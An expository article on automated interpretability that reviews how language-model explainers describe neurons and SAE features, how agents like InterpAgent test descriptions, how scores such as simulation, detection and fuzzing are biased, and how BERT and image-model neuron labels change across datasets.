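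Paulo and colleagues later built a similar pipeline for SAE features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The prompt contains 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and a list after each excerpt gives the strength of each activation. The explainer's instructions are to summarize the pattern concisely and ignore uninformative excerpts. A few solved examples come before the real excerpts. In one, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the correct description is common idioms in text with a positive tone.

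Changes to this prompt made little difference. In the test where a scorer judges which excerpts activate a feature, median accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.73 when Paulo and colleagues left out the activation strengths. It was also 0.73 when they asked the explainer to reason step by step before answering. For comparison, a description of a different, randomly chosen feature scored 0.51.

The choice of explainer mattered a little more. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.70 and 0.74, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75. People who described 100 features scored 0.74, so on this test their descriptions were no better than the best automatic ones. But when a model had to use the descriptions to predict how strongly each token activates the feature, the human descriptions scored 0.36 and the best automatic ones 0.30. The human descriptions seem to contain details that help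 only with this harder task.

The explainer receives only excerpts on which the feature is active, so it can't check whether its description is too broad. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer described a feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The feature activates on the "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", for instance. The description scored 0.43, worse than guessing, when a scorer used it to judge whole excerpts. Verbs of this kind occur in almost any passage, and the description doesn't identify the ones that activate the feature. A few similar sentences that don't activate the feature might have helped the explainer write a narrower description.

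Descriptions can also be too narrow to cover the examples in the prompt. For another feature, the excerpts shown to the explainer include "will return to", "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer's description refers to prepositions and verbs that express movement or change, often a return. The idea is right, but the restriction to prepositions and verbs excludes the last excerpt, where "return" is a noun.

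The prompt also includes an instruction not to list several possible interpretations, which keeps the entries short and easy to search. For a polysemantic unit, however, the explainer then has to leave out at least one of its meanings or find a vague phrase that covers them all.

### Choosing among many descriptions

A language model can write a different description each time it reads the same examples, so a pipeline can generate several and keep the best. Choi and colleagues had the explainer write 25 candidates per neuron from the neuron's top activating examples. They chose among these using a *simulator*, a model they had fine-tuned to predict activations from a description.

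Running a large commercial model this often for every neuron would be expensive, so the Transluce team used distillation, training a small model to imitate the output of a costlier procedure. The resulting explainer has 8 billion parameters, no more than the model it describes. With selection, its descriptions scored higher on average than the human expert's, whereas in 2023 human descriptions still scored higher than GPT-4's on OpenAI's neurons. The two studies used different neurons and scorers, so comparing them doesn't measure progress directly. Together with the results for SAE features, though, they suggest that the explainer's general ability is no longer the main obstacle.

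The highest of 25 scores tends to overstate how good the description is, because each score comes from a limited number of excerpts and is partly luck. If 25 descriptions are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top scorer will on average appear about 0.10 better than it is. To get a fair score, a pipeline has to test the chosen description again on excerpts that were not used to select it.

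Selection also favours descriptions that help the simulator, which may not be the ones that help a reader. Sample words such as "off-policy" in the specimen entry on reinforcement learning probably raised its score, but they give a reader little help in working out what the pattern excludes.

More candidates can't make up for missing evidence, either, because all 25 come from the same top examples.

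### Agents that test their own descriptions

A person studying a neuron tests their first guess by writing a few new sentences and checking whether the neuron is active on them, then revises the guess. OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2023. It asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description. These revisions raised the scores.

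MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is built around such experiments. It is an *agent*, a language model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results. MAIA works on image models, and Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that its tools can select activating images, generate new images and edit existing ones. To test whether a neuron responds to dogs on grass, for instance, the agent could edit out the grass and measure the neuron's response again. One-pass explainers can't do this because they use only what is in the probe dataset. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that an agent with so much freedom is complicated and hard to follow, which is why LINE repeats the same few steps for every neuron.

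Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, brought the approach to language models with a system named InterpAgent. One part of it looks for units related to a topic that the user names. The other part improves the description of a given unit:

1. Start with one or more descriptions, which can come from an existing index or from the unit's top activating examples.
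2. For each description, write 12 texts that should activate the unit if the description is right, and 12 similar texts that should not.
3. Run all 24 texts through the subject model and record the activations.
4. Rank the descriptions on seven measures. Some compare the activations on the two groups of texts, and others ask a language model how well the description fits the examples.
5. Look at the measures on which a description did worst, and write a revised version that differs from earlier attempts.
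6. Stop when the best description no longer changes or after a fixed number of rounds. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, report both and flag the unit as polysemantic.

Unlike the one-pass explainers, the agent sees texts on which the unit is inactive, and it can choose them to settle a particular doubt.

The clearest success was with an SAE feature in a Gemma 2 model. The explainer's one-pass description gave the subject of the top examples (expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting) but not their language. Texts written to match this description activated the feature no more than their controls did. The revised descriptions all mention informal French, and for the best of them, the activations of the two groups of texts differed by 2.5 standard deviations.

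The detailed results for this feature also show how noisy the tests are. The four revisions have nearly identical wording, and all describe informal French in discussions of technology. Yet the differences between matching texts and controls were 2.5, 2.2, 1.4 and −0.7 standard deviations. In the last case, the matching texts activated the feature less than the controls did. The variation probably comes from which 24 texts the agent happened to write, since such small changes in wording can hardly explain it. The revisions also all keep the original description's reference to technology, and it isn't clear from the results whether informal French about cooking would activate the feature just as strongly.

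Revision can make a description worse. Another feature's original description was about medical research. The agent's revisions changed it to pharmacology and geometry terms, in three cases with Spanish word forms, and all the revisions ranked below the original. A different description, "Coding snippets and equations", ranked slightly above the original, and the system flagged the feature as polysemantic.

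For almost 2,000 features, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original description with up to four revisions and counted how often each ranked best. The last row of the table shows the result expected if all five descriptions were equally good.

| Language model | Features | Original ranked best | A revision ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
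| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Expected by chance | | 20% | 80% |

They interpret these figures as a consistent improvement over one-pass descriptions, but four revisions compete against one original, so a revision should win four times out of five by chance. Gemini's result is almost exactly that. Claude's is three percentage points higher, which could easily be luck with only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original won nearly twice as often as chance would predict, which suggests that the average revision was worse than the original.

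Testing can still be useful. It corrected the description of the French feature, and keeping the best of five descriptions may well work better than keeping the first. But Transluce's method also keeps the best of several, without any agent. Showing that the revisions themselves help would require comparing them with four more one-pass descriptions of each feature, and scoring the best description from each set on new texts.

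InterpAgent can also describe neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried it on a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, which tends to give its MLP neurons clearer meanings. They selected one neuron for each of 14 kinds of code and tested whether each neuron's description could predict which new snippets would activate it. The mean accuracy was 75%, and 12 of the 14 descriptions did better than chance. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron that responds to Python's error-handling statements and 69% for one that responds to class definitions. Results were worse for patterns that depend more on context, because suitable test snippets were harder for the language model to write. Neurons in ordinary language models are more polysemantic, so they would presumably be harder to describe.

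The agent bases its test texts on descriptions it already has, so it mostly looks for errors close to its current guess. It could find the French pattern because the top activating examples were in French. The agent would probably also miss an unrelated pattern that is absent from the probe dataset, because none of its descriptions would lead it to write a suitable test.

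## Scoring a description

Transluce's pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of its 25 candidate descriptions, so the choice of score affects what an index contains as well as how good it looks. All the common scores compare a scorer's predictions with the unit's real activations, but they differ in what the scorer has to predict.

The texts used for scoring have to be held out from the explainer, because otherwise a description could score well by listing words from the examples it was based on. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 18 scoring measures into a common mathematical form in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and they insist on this separation whichever measure a pipeline uses.

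### Too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI uses a unit that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a description can fail. The example seems to be based on a real neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the OpenAI team that indexed GPT-2 XL, credit their colleague Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the automatic descriptions were too broad.

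All the numbers for this unit are invented. Suppose a million tokens of held-out text contain "stop" 100 times: 12 times after "don't", 8 times after "won't", and 80 times elsewhere, as in "bus stop". The unit is active on 20 tokens. Two fractions measure how well a description picks out those 20:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{tokens that fit the description and activate the unit}}{\text{tokens that fit the description}}$$

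$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{tokens that fit the description and activate the unit}}{\text{tokens that activate the unit}}$$

| Description | Tokens that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" (too broad) | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Neither description is right, but the narrow one is closer. Measured by intersection over union, which Network Dissection uses for images, its overlap with the unit's activity is 12/20, or 0.60, compared with 20/100, or 0.20, for the broad one. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low whenever either is low, is 0.75 for the narrow description and 0.33 for the broad one.

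Many studies check a unit's description by asking people whether it fits the examples that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that this measures only recall. For a unit that responds to the word "stop", the description "English words" would get the same perfect score as "the word 'stop'". Oikarinen and other colleagues later called the results of such checks unreliable for this reason in *Beyond Top Activations*.

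### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 index introduced *simulation*, the score that most later work builds on and the kind shown in the specimen entry. OpenAI's scorer predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $p_i$ and the real ones $a_i$, where $\bar p$ and $\bar a$ are their averages:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

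The correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that real activations don't run from 0 to 10. Researchers still use this formula, for instance in *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for describing polysemantic neurons.

Simulation would rank the two "stop" descriptions correctly if it covered enough ordinary text. For a rarely active unit whose activations all have about the same strength, $r$ is very nearly the square root of precision times recall. Over the whole million tokens, that gives 0.45 for the broad description and 0.77 for the narrow one.

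Predicting a million activations for every unit takes far too much computation, and small random samples don't work. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's random-only score used five random excerpts. If each were 64 tokens long, they would have less than a 1% chance of containing even one activation of the "stop" unit. If the unit is inactive throughout, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

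OpenAI therefore also calculated a *top-and-random* score, which adds five top activating excerpts to the five random ones. Suppose three of these top excerpts contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop". A scorer with the broad description predicts activity on exactly the right five tokens unless "stop" appears somewhere else, and the chance of that in the random excerpts is under 3%. So the broad description scores 1.00, while the narrow one misses the two cases of "won't stop" and scores 0.77. The worse description now scores higher because the sample contains many tokens that can show a description is too narrow but almost none that can show it is too broad. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) also criticizes top-and-random scoring for penalizing predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high.

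Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested for this bias. They took the concept that best fitted each neuron and made it too broad by attaching its label to randomly chosen extra inputs until it covered twice as many inputs as before. A sound measure should give the broadened concept a lower score. Correlation did so for 99.9% of neurons when the inputs were a uniform random sample, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling.

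Top-and-random scores also tend to be higher than scores on random text, even when a description's only fault is an omission. Suppose that in every million tokens, the "stop" unit has an activation of 10 on its 20 usual tokens and a weak activation of 2 on 500 unrelated ones. A description that names both "don't" and "won't" but not the unrelated tokens would score only 0.71 on a large random sample, because the many weak activations make up half the variation. The top excerpts would contain hardly any of the unrelated tokens, so the same description's top-and-random score would be 1.00 or very close to it.

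In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on OpenAI's method, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report this pattern for GPT-2 XL, where scores on random text were generally quite low and top-and-random scores were more encouraging. They say the higher scores are still worth publishing because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that fits all its activity, and it is useful to know whether the method can describe the strongest part. OpenAI was fairly careful in its own wording. It said that a score of at least 0.8 meant a description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a much weaker claim than saying it accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour.

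### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting the strength of each activation is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. A feature's activation is zero on nearly every token, so knowing only whether the feature is active is enough to predict most of the variation. They and EleutherAI treat a description as a rule for sorting texts into two groups.

In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the unit. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. The score was the balanced accuracy:

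$$\tfrac12\left(\text{share of activating passages accepted}+\text{share of inactive passages rejected}\right)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 on detection. The scorer doesn't need to find the token that activated the neuron, so a description can score well by identifying the right kind of passage even if it is wrong about the word.

In *fuzzing*, named after the practice of testing software with faulty input, the scorer reads passages in which double angle brackets mark certain tokens, and judges whether those tokens fit the description. EleutherAI took 70 activating passages per feature and marked the active tokens in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. This checks whether a description identifies the right tokens, but the scorer gets much more help than in simulation because it only has to judge tokens that are already marked.

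The table gives the balanced accuracy of the two "stop" descriptions when the scorer applies them without mistakes and, of the 50 genuine examples, 30 contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop".

| Test | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Detection against 20 random passages | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Detection against 20 passages with "stop" in other contexts | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing with 20 randomly misplaced marks | 1.00 | 0.80 |

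Random passages are easy to reject because the unit is so rarely active. Twenty passages of 32 tokens have about a 5% chance of containing "stop", so the test almost never includes a passage that would show the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Random passages therefore can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. The problem gets worse with larger dictionaries, whose features tend to be rarer and more specific.

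A good score is also less impressive than it looks when the unit rarely activates. Suppose a scorer accepts every activating passage and 1% of the others. With 100 passages of each kind, it makes one mistake and its precision is 0.99. But if only one passage in 1,000 activates the unit in ordinary text, the scorer will accept about ten inactive passages for every activating one, and its precision will be about 0.09.

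Balanced accuracy can barely change when a description is too broad, even on a large uniform sample. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng doubled the coverage of the right concept, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54% of neurons. If a concept occurs in one input in 1,000, doubling its coverage adds wrong labels to about 0.1% of the remaining inputs, which lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0005.

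The second row of the table shows the effect of harder negatives, but a pipeline has to find them without knowing the right answer. EleutherAI tried using passages that activate similar SAE features, meaning features whose directions are close together. For example, a feature for "stop" in general might supply the passages about bus stops. But similar features are often active on the same passages, and EleutherAI's method did not fully account for this.

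Another approach, which EleutherAI calls generation scoring, is to have a language model write new texts from the description and count how many activate the unit. The broad description, "the word 'stop'", would score badly because many of the resulting sentences would leave the unit inactive. The narrow one would score perfectly, because every "don't stop" sentence activates the unit and nothing prompts the model to write "won't stop". Generation scoring thus has the opposite bias, favoring narrow descriptions. When EleutherAI asked for ten texts per description, none of the texts activated the feature for a significant fraction of 300 descriptions, but it couldn't tell whether the descriptions or the model writing the texts caused the failures.

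Fuzzing also doesn't penalize a description for ignoring context, because all its passages activate the unit and so the right context is always present. The effect can be large. The SAE feature described earlier as verbs that link a subject to additional information had a description that scored only 0.43 on detection but 0.9 on fuzzing, where it only had to fit the marked verbs.

Simulation can expose vagueness that fuzzing misses. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as links containing query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer can easily recognise that the marks are on a link, but in simulation it must work out which parts of the address activate the feature, and the description doesn't help with that.

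### Embedding, surprisal and purity

Two other scores from Paulo and colleagues take less compute and don't involve asking a language model questions. Each method gives every passage a number, and the score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen inactive one. As with balanced accuracy, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For the *embedding* score, a small model converts the description and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each passage's number is the cosine similarity between its list and the description's, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. This works like a search engine with the description as the query. It favors descriptions of a topic and does badly when a unit responds to one small word in passages on many subjects. For example, one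 feature is active on words such as "plus" that add something to what came before. Its description mentions conjunctions and additional information, and scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about installation costs doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions.

A description can also score high on embedding and low on simulation. One description, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement and progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mention motion, but the scorer couldn't predict which words would activate the feature. In a passage with the phrase "to close down", it chose "waited" and a "to" from elsewhere in the passage.

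The *surprisal* score measures whether the description makes a passage easier to predict. A language model calculates the probability of passage $x$ after reading the description $z$, and again after reading the uninformative phrase $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The passage's number is the difference:

$$V(x)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid z_0)$$

If the description raises the probability of "stop" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and changes nothing else, $V$ is log 10, or about 2.3. A useful description should raise $V$ more for activating passages than for inactive ones. The broad description of the "stop" unit would raise $V$ just as much for a passage about a bus stop, but randomly chosen inactive passages would seldom include such a passage. The score also depends on how well the language model uses the description, and Paulo and colleagues think their current version could be improved.

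*Purity* measures how high the passages that match a description rank when passages are sorted by the unit's activation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure from FADE, an evaluation framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025. A scorer rates each passage 0 if it doesn't express the described concept, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does. The pipeline discards the passages rated 1, sorts the rest from highest to lowest activation and calculates the *average precision*. For each passage rated 2, it calculates what share of the passages from the top of the ranking down to that one are rated 2, then averages these shares.

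Suppose the "stop" unit's ranking begins with "don't stop", "won't stop", "don't stop" and "won't stop", followed by two unrelated passages. With the narrow description, the passages rated 2 are in first and third place. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83. With the broad description, it is 1.00. Purity falls mainly when the unit responds strongly to something outside the description, so it is useful for finding polysemantic units. Passages about bus stops would lower the broad description's score, but only if the sample contained some. Purity can also fail to show that a description is too narrow, because it leaves out partial matches. If the scorer gave "won't stop" a 1 for being close to the narrow description, those passages would be excluded and the narrow description would also score 1.00.

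### How far the scores agree

In 2024, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. It regarded the comparison as a sanity check and did not treat simulation as the true measure of quality.

Paulo and colleagues later compared simulation with four of their own scores on the same 800 descriptions, which came from four layers of the 131,000-feature autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the Pearson correlation for each pair.

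| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Detection | | | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

These results fit the earlier one quite well. If detection and fuzzing vary by similar amounts, their average should have a correlation of about 0.64 with simulation. But fuzzing correlates with simulation much more strongly than detection does, which the single figure from 2024 did not show. Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend on finding the right passages, and a description can easily be good enough for one but not the other. Some of the disagreement comes from the scorer. On a smaller set of 100 features, simulation agreed slightly better with every other score when Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the predictions instead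 of Llama 3.1 70B.

Pipelines also use the same name for different tests, which makes scores from separate studies hard to compare. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues used the ten passages that activated a feature most strongly and ten random ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled passages from the whole activation range. The strongest passages are usually easier to recognise. Van der Ben and colleagues also define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they print, they ask for one number per text, which would make it more like a graded form of detection. They found that many scores change a lot when a pipeline draws different examples for the same feature.

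Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgement. People read 700 passages for 81 features and rated on a four-point scale how well the description fitted each passage. The rank correlation with these ratings, which compares only the order of the features, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The top rating was for a description that "describes the activation of the tokens", which suggests that the raters saw passages where the feature was active. If so, like raters who see only a unit's strongest examples, they would have had no reason to mark down the description "the word 'stop'".

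## When a neuron means different things on different datasets

A description can score well on one dataset and still miss what the unit does on others. A unit can even seem to have a clear, simple meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues called this an *interpretability illusion* in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for other programs to use, instead of continuing the text.

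The neurons in their study differ from those in most of the indexes described so far. BERT places a special marker at the start of every sentence, and its last layer outputs 768 numbers for that marker, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. Each neuron therefore has one activation per sentence instead of one per token, and it belongs to the layer's output rather than to the middle of an MLP.

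They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the top activating sentences from each collection separately. The table shows what they found for neuron 221.

| Corpus | Sentences | Top activating sentences of neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means, such as songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears |
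| QNLI, a question-answering dataset with passages from Wikipedia | 58,645 | Events introduced by a date, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat |
| A random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | Not reported |

An index built on the Quora questions would list neuron 221 under song meanings. The entry would look correct, because its examples have the highest activations in that corpus and the description fits them.

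### How often the patterns appeared

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a *random direction*, a randomly weighted sum of all 768 neurons, and the rest contained randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three kinds it was. A pattern could be a subject, a phrase or an aspect of form such as sentence length, and it had to fit at least three of the sentences.

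| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences also fitted more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets in which people found a pattern.

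The top sentences for random directions had a pattern as often as those for single neurons, even though there is no particular reason why an arbitrary mixture of 768 neurons should stand for one concept. This result does the most to undermine the usual way of reading top examples, because it makes a clear pattern in the top ten very weak evidence that a neuron in this layer has a meaning of its own. In Bau and colleagues' test on an image classifier, however, random mixtures did much worse than single units.

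The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after Bolukbasi and colleagues merged patterns with equivalent meanings. It isn't clear how many neurons this average covers. Examining 25 neurons on every corpus would give 100 sets of sentences, but the published counts for the separate corpora are five, eight, six and six, which add up to 25. A polysemantic neuron might also show more than one pattern across four samples of the same corpus, and the study doesn't measure how often this happens. The 2.5 patterns therefore can't all be attributed to the change of dataset, although the abrupt changes in neuron 221 are hard to explain any other way.

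### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, partly to how BERT arranges sentences, and partly to the annotators.

When sentences are represented as points in a 768-dimensional space, the four corpora occupy largely separate regions, and a linear classifier can usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The top sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each corpus, so those from one corpus need not resemble those from another, even if their activations are equally high.

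This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns by BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. If one sentence about songs has a high activation, its neighbours probably do too, and they are probably also about songs. So the top ten sentences can share a subject just because they are neighbours, whatever the neuron responds to in general.

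They tested this by comparing the similarities between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus with the similarities among the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences are simply a group of neighbours, the two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The overlap between the two histograms, again calculated as intersection over union, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from this local grouping. The higher overlap for directions with a pattern supports them, but 0.026 is still small, and the figure depends on the bin width of the histograms. The test therefore shows that local grouping contributes to the patterns, but not that it accounts for most of them.

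A few unusual sentences also appear at the top of many neurons' lists. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons had top sentences with quotation marks inside quotation marks. All three published song questions for neuron 221 have them too, so its "song" pattern may be more about odd punctuation than music. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of the sentences.

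People sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25. The two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 38% of the random sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
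- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept forms clusters of similar sentences, but there is no direction in which it becomes steadily more common.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how a list of top examples can mix these up. Each sentence has a horizontal position $x$ and a vertical position $y$, and the neuron's activation is $x$, regardless of $y$. Each row of the table describes a cluster, and all clusters have the same number of sentences. The last two columns each give the share of the cluster's sentences that contain a certain word.

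| Corpus | Subject | $x$ (activation) | $y$ | Contain "was" | Contain "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | 6 | 10 | 15% | 20% |
| Questions | Cookery | 3 | 9 | 10% | 12% |
| Questions | Songs | 1 | 12 | 5% | 4% |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 6 | 0 | 60% | 1% |
| Encyclopedia | Villages | 3 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Encyclopedia | Minerals | 1 | −1 | 40% | 1% |

The word "was" becomes more common as $x$ increases in both corpora, so it behaves like a global concept. "Best" becomes more common only among the questions, so it is a dataset-level concept. Songs are a local concept because song questions occur at both the highest and the lowest activations, with cooking in between.

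The top ten sentences would all be about songs in the question dataset and about dated events in the encyclopedia. These two clusters have the same activation although they are ten units apart, over three times the distance between the first song cluster and cookery. Only one or two of the ten song questions would contain "was", so a person or an explainer would almost certainly miss the one thing the neuron tracks in both corpora.

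Bolukbasi and colleagues give another reason top examples may hide a global concept. A direction can align with several concepts at once. If a direction combines ten concepts and each sentence expresses only one, the top ten sentences might contain a single example of each. Readers would then see no pattern, even though each concept becomes more common along that direction.

### Trends that hold on every corpus

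To look for global concepts without relying on top examples, Bolukbasi and colleagues used as stand-ins 915 individual tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a token's count rose at every step or fell at every step. In the Quora questions, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as neuron 275's activation increases.

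| Corpora on which the trend had to appear | Share of neuron-token pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6%, average about 27% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Only about one in fourteen of the trends visible on a single corpus appears on all four. If a word becomes steadily more common in the novels as a neuron's activation rises, it usually shows no steady trend elsewhere.

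The remaining 1.9% is still far above chance. Five groups can come in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these are steady trends, so the chance of a trend on one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. Bolukbasi and colleagues give this figure as their baseline, and next to it 1.9% looks like nothing. But 1.7% applies to a single corpus. The chance of a steady trend on all four, if the orders are random and independent, is

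$$\left(\frac{1}{60}\right)^4=\frac{1}{12{,}960{,}000}$$

The 768 neurons and 915 tokens form about 703,000 pairs. Over 13,000 of these (1.9%) had a trend on all four corpora, whereas chance alone would most likely produce none.

A stricter comparison takes the high rates on single corpora as given and assumes that the trends are unrelated across corpora. Multiplying the four rates then gives an expected share of 0.5%, and the observed share is nearly four times that. Some of this excess could arise because common tokens have less noisy counts and so show steady trends more easily on any corpus, but that wouldn't make the trends point in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, all four would agree in one case out of eight. According to the published shares, they agree in more than 80% of cases.

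BERT does seem to have some global directions, but they don't resemble the patterns in the lists of top sentences. The tokens that show a trend on all four corpora for the largest number of neurons are mainly grammatical words, such as "can" (120 neurons), "is" (99) and "she" (70). The only word among the top twenty with an obvious subject is "god". Some of these trends may only reflect sentence length, because longer sentences contain more of nearly every common word. An index entry such as "sentences with slightly more auxiliary verbs" might be more accurate than "questions about song meanings", but few people would find it useful.

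### Whether other language models have the same problem

The study covers one model, a few dozen directions and a single summary vector per sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they leave a full analysis of earlier layers, activations of individual tokens and other models to future work.

There are reasons to expect both better and worse results for the units in current indexes. The random-direction result suggests that single positions in BERT's output have no special status, but neurons in the middle of an MLP may have one, as Arora and colleagues argue, and so may SAE features. Activations of individual tokens also show the reader which word activated the unit, which one number for a whole sentence can't do. However, only the second of BERT's problems depends on how the model arranges sentences. A narrow corpus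 can hide part of any unit's behaviour, and people and explainers can misread any list.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) questions SAE features too. It tests how well Anthropic's published findings about interpretable features carry over to an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 32 public autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. The case in the title looks like the "buffer" and "Buffy" feature described earlier, since the two words are unrelated but begin with the same letters. Such a feature would seem to respond only to coffee if the probe dataset mentioned coffee often and coffins rarely.

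Paulo and colleagues found similar accuracy for descriptions based on RedPajama and on the Pile, but this doesn't rule out the illusion for SAE features. Two sets of descriptions can have the same median accuracy even if they describe the same features differently. A direct test would be to describe each feature separately on several corpora and compare the descriptions. Repeating this on several samples of one corpus would show how much the descriptions vary even when the corpus stays the same.

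### Image models

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran something close to this test for image classifiers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They applied Network Dissection to a scene-recognition network, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, so a standard index would have combined them. The comparison covers 123 neurons that passed the method's overlap threshold of 0.04 on both.

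| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Overlap | Label from Pascal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | 0.082 | Potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | Autobus | 0.067 | Bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | Horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | Bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues judged the two labels to be very different for roughly half of the neurons (60 according to their main text, 69 according to their appendix). The two datasets have different names for the same things, but this explains only some of the mismatches. Neuron 257 was labelled "tent" on ADE20k but had a much stronger match with buses on Pascal, even though ADE20k also has a label for buses, as neuron 386 shows.

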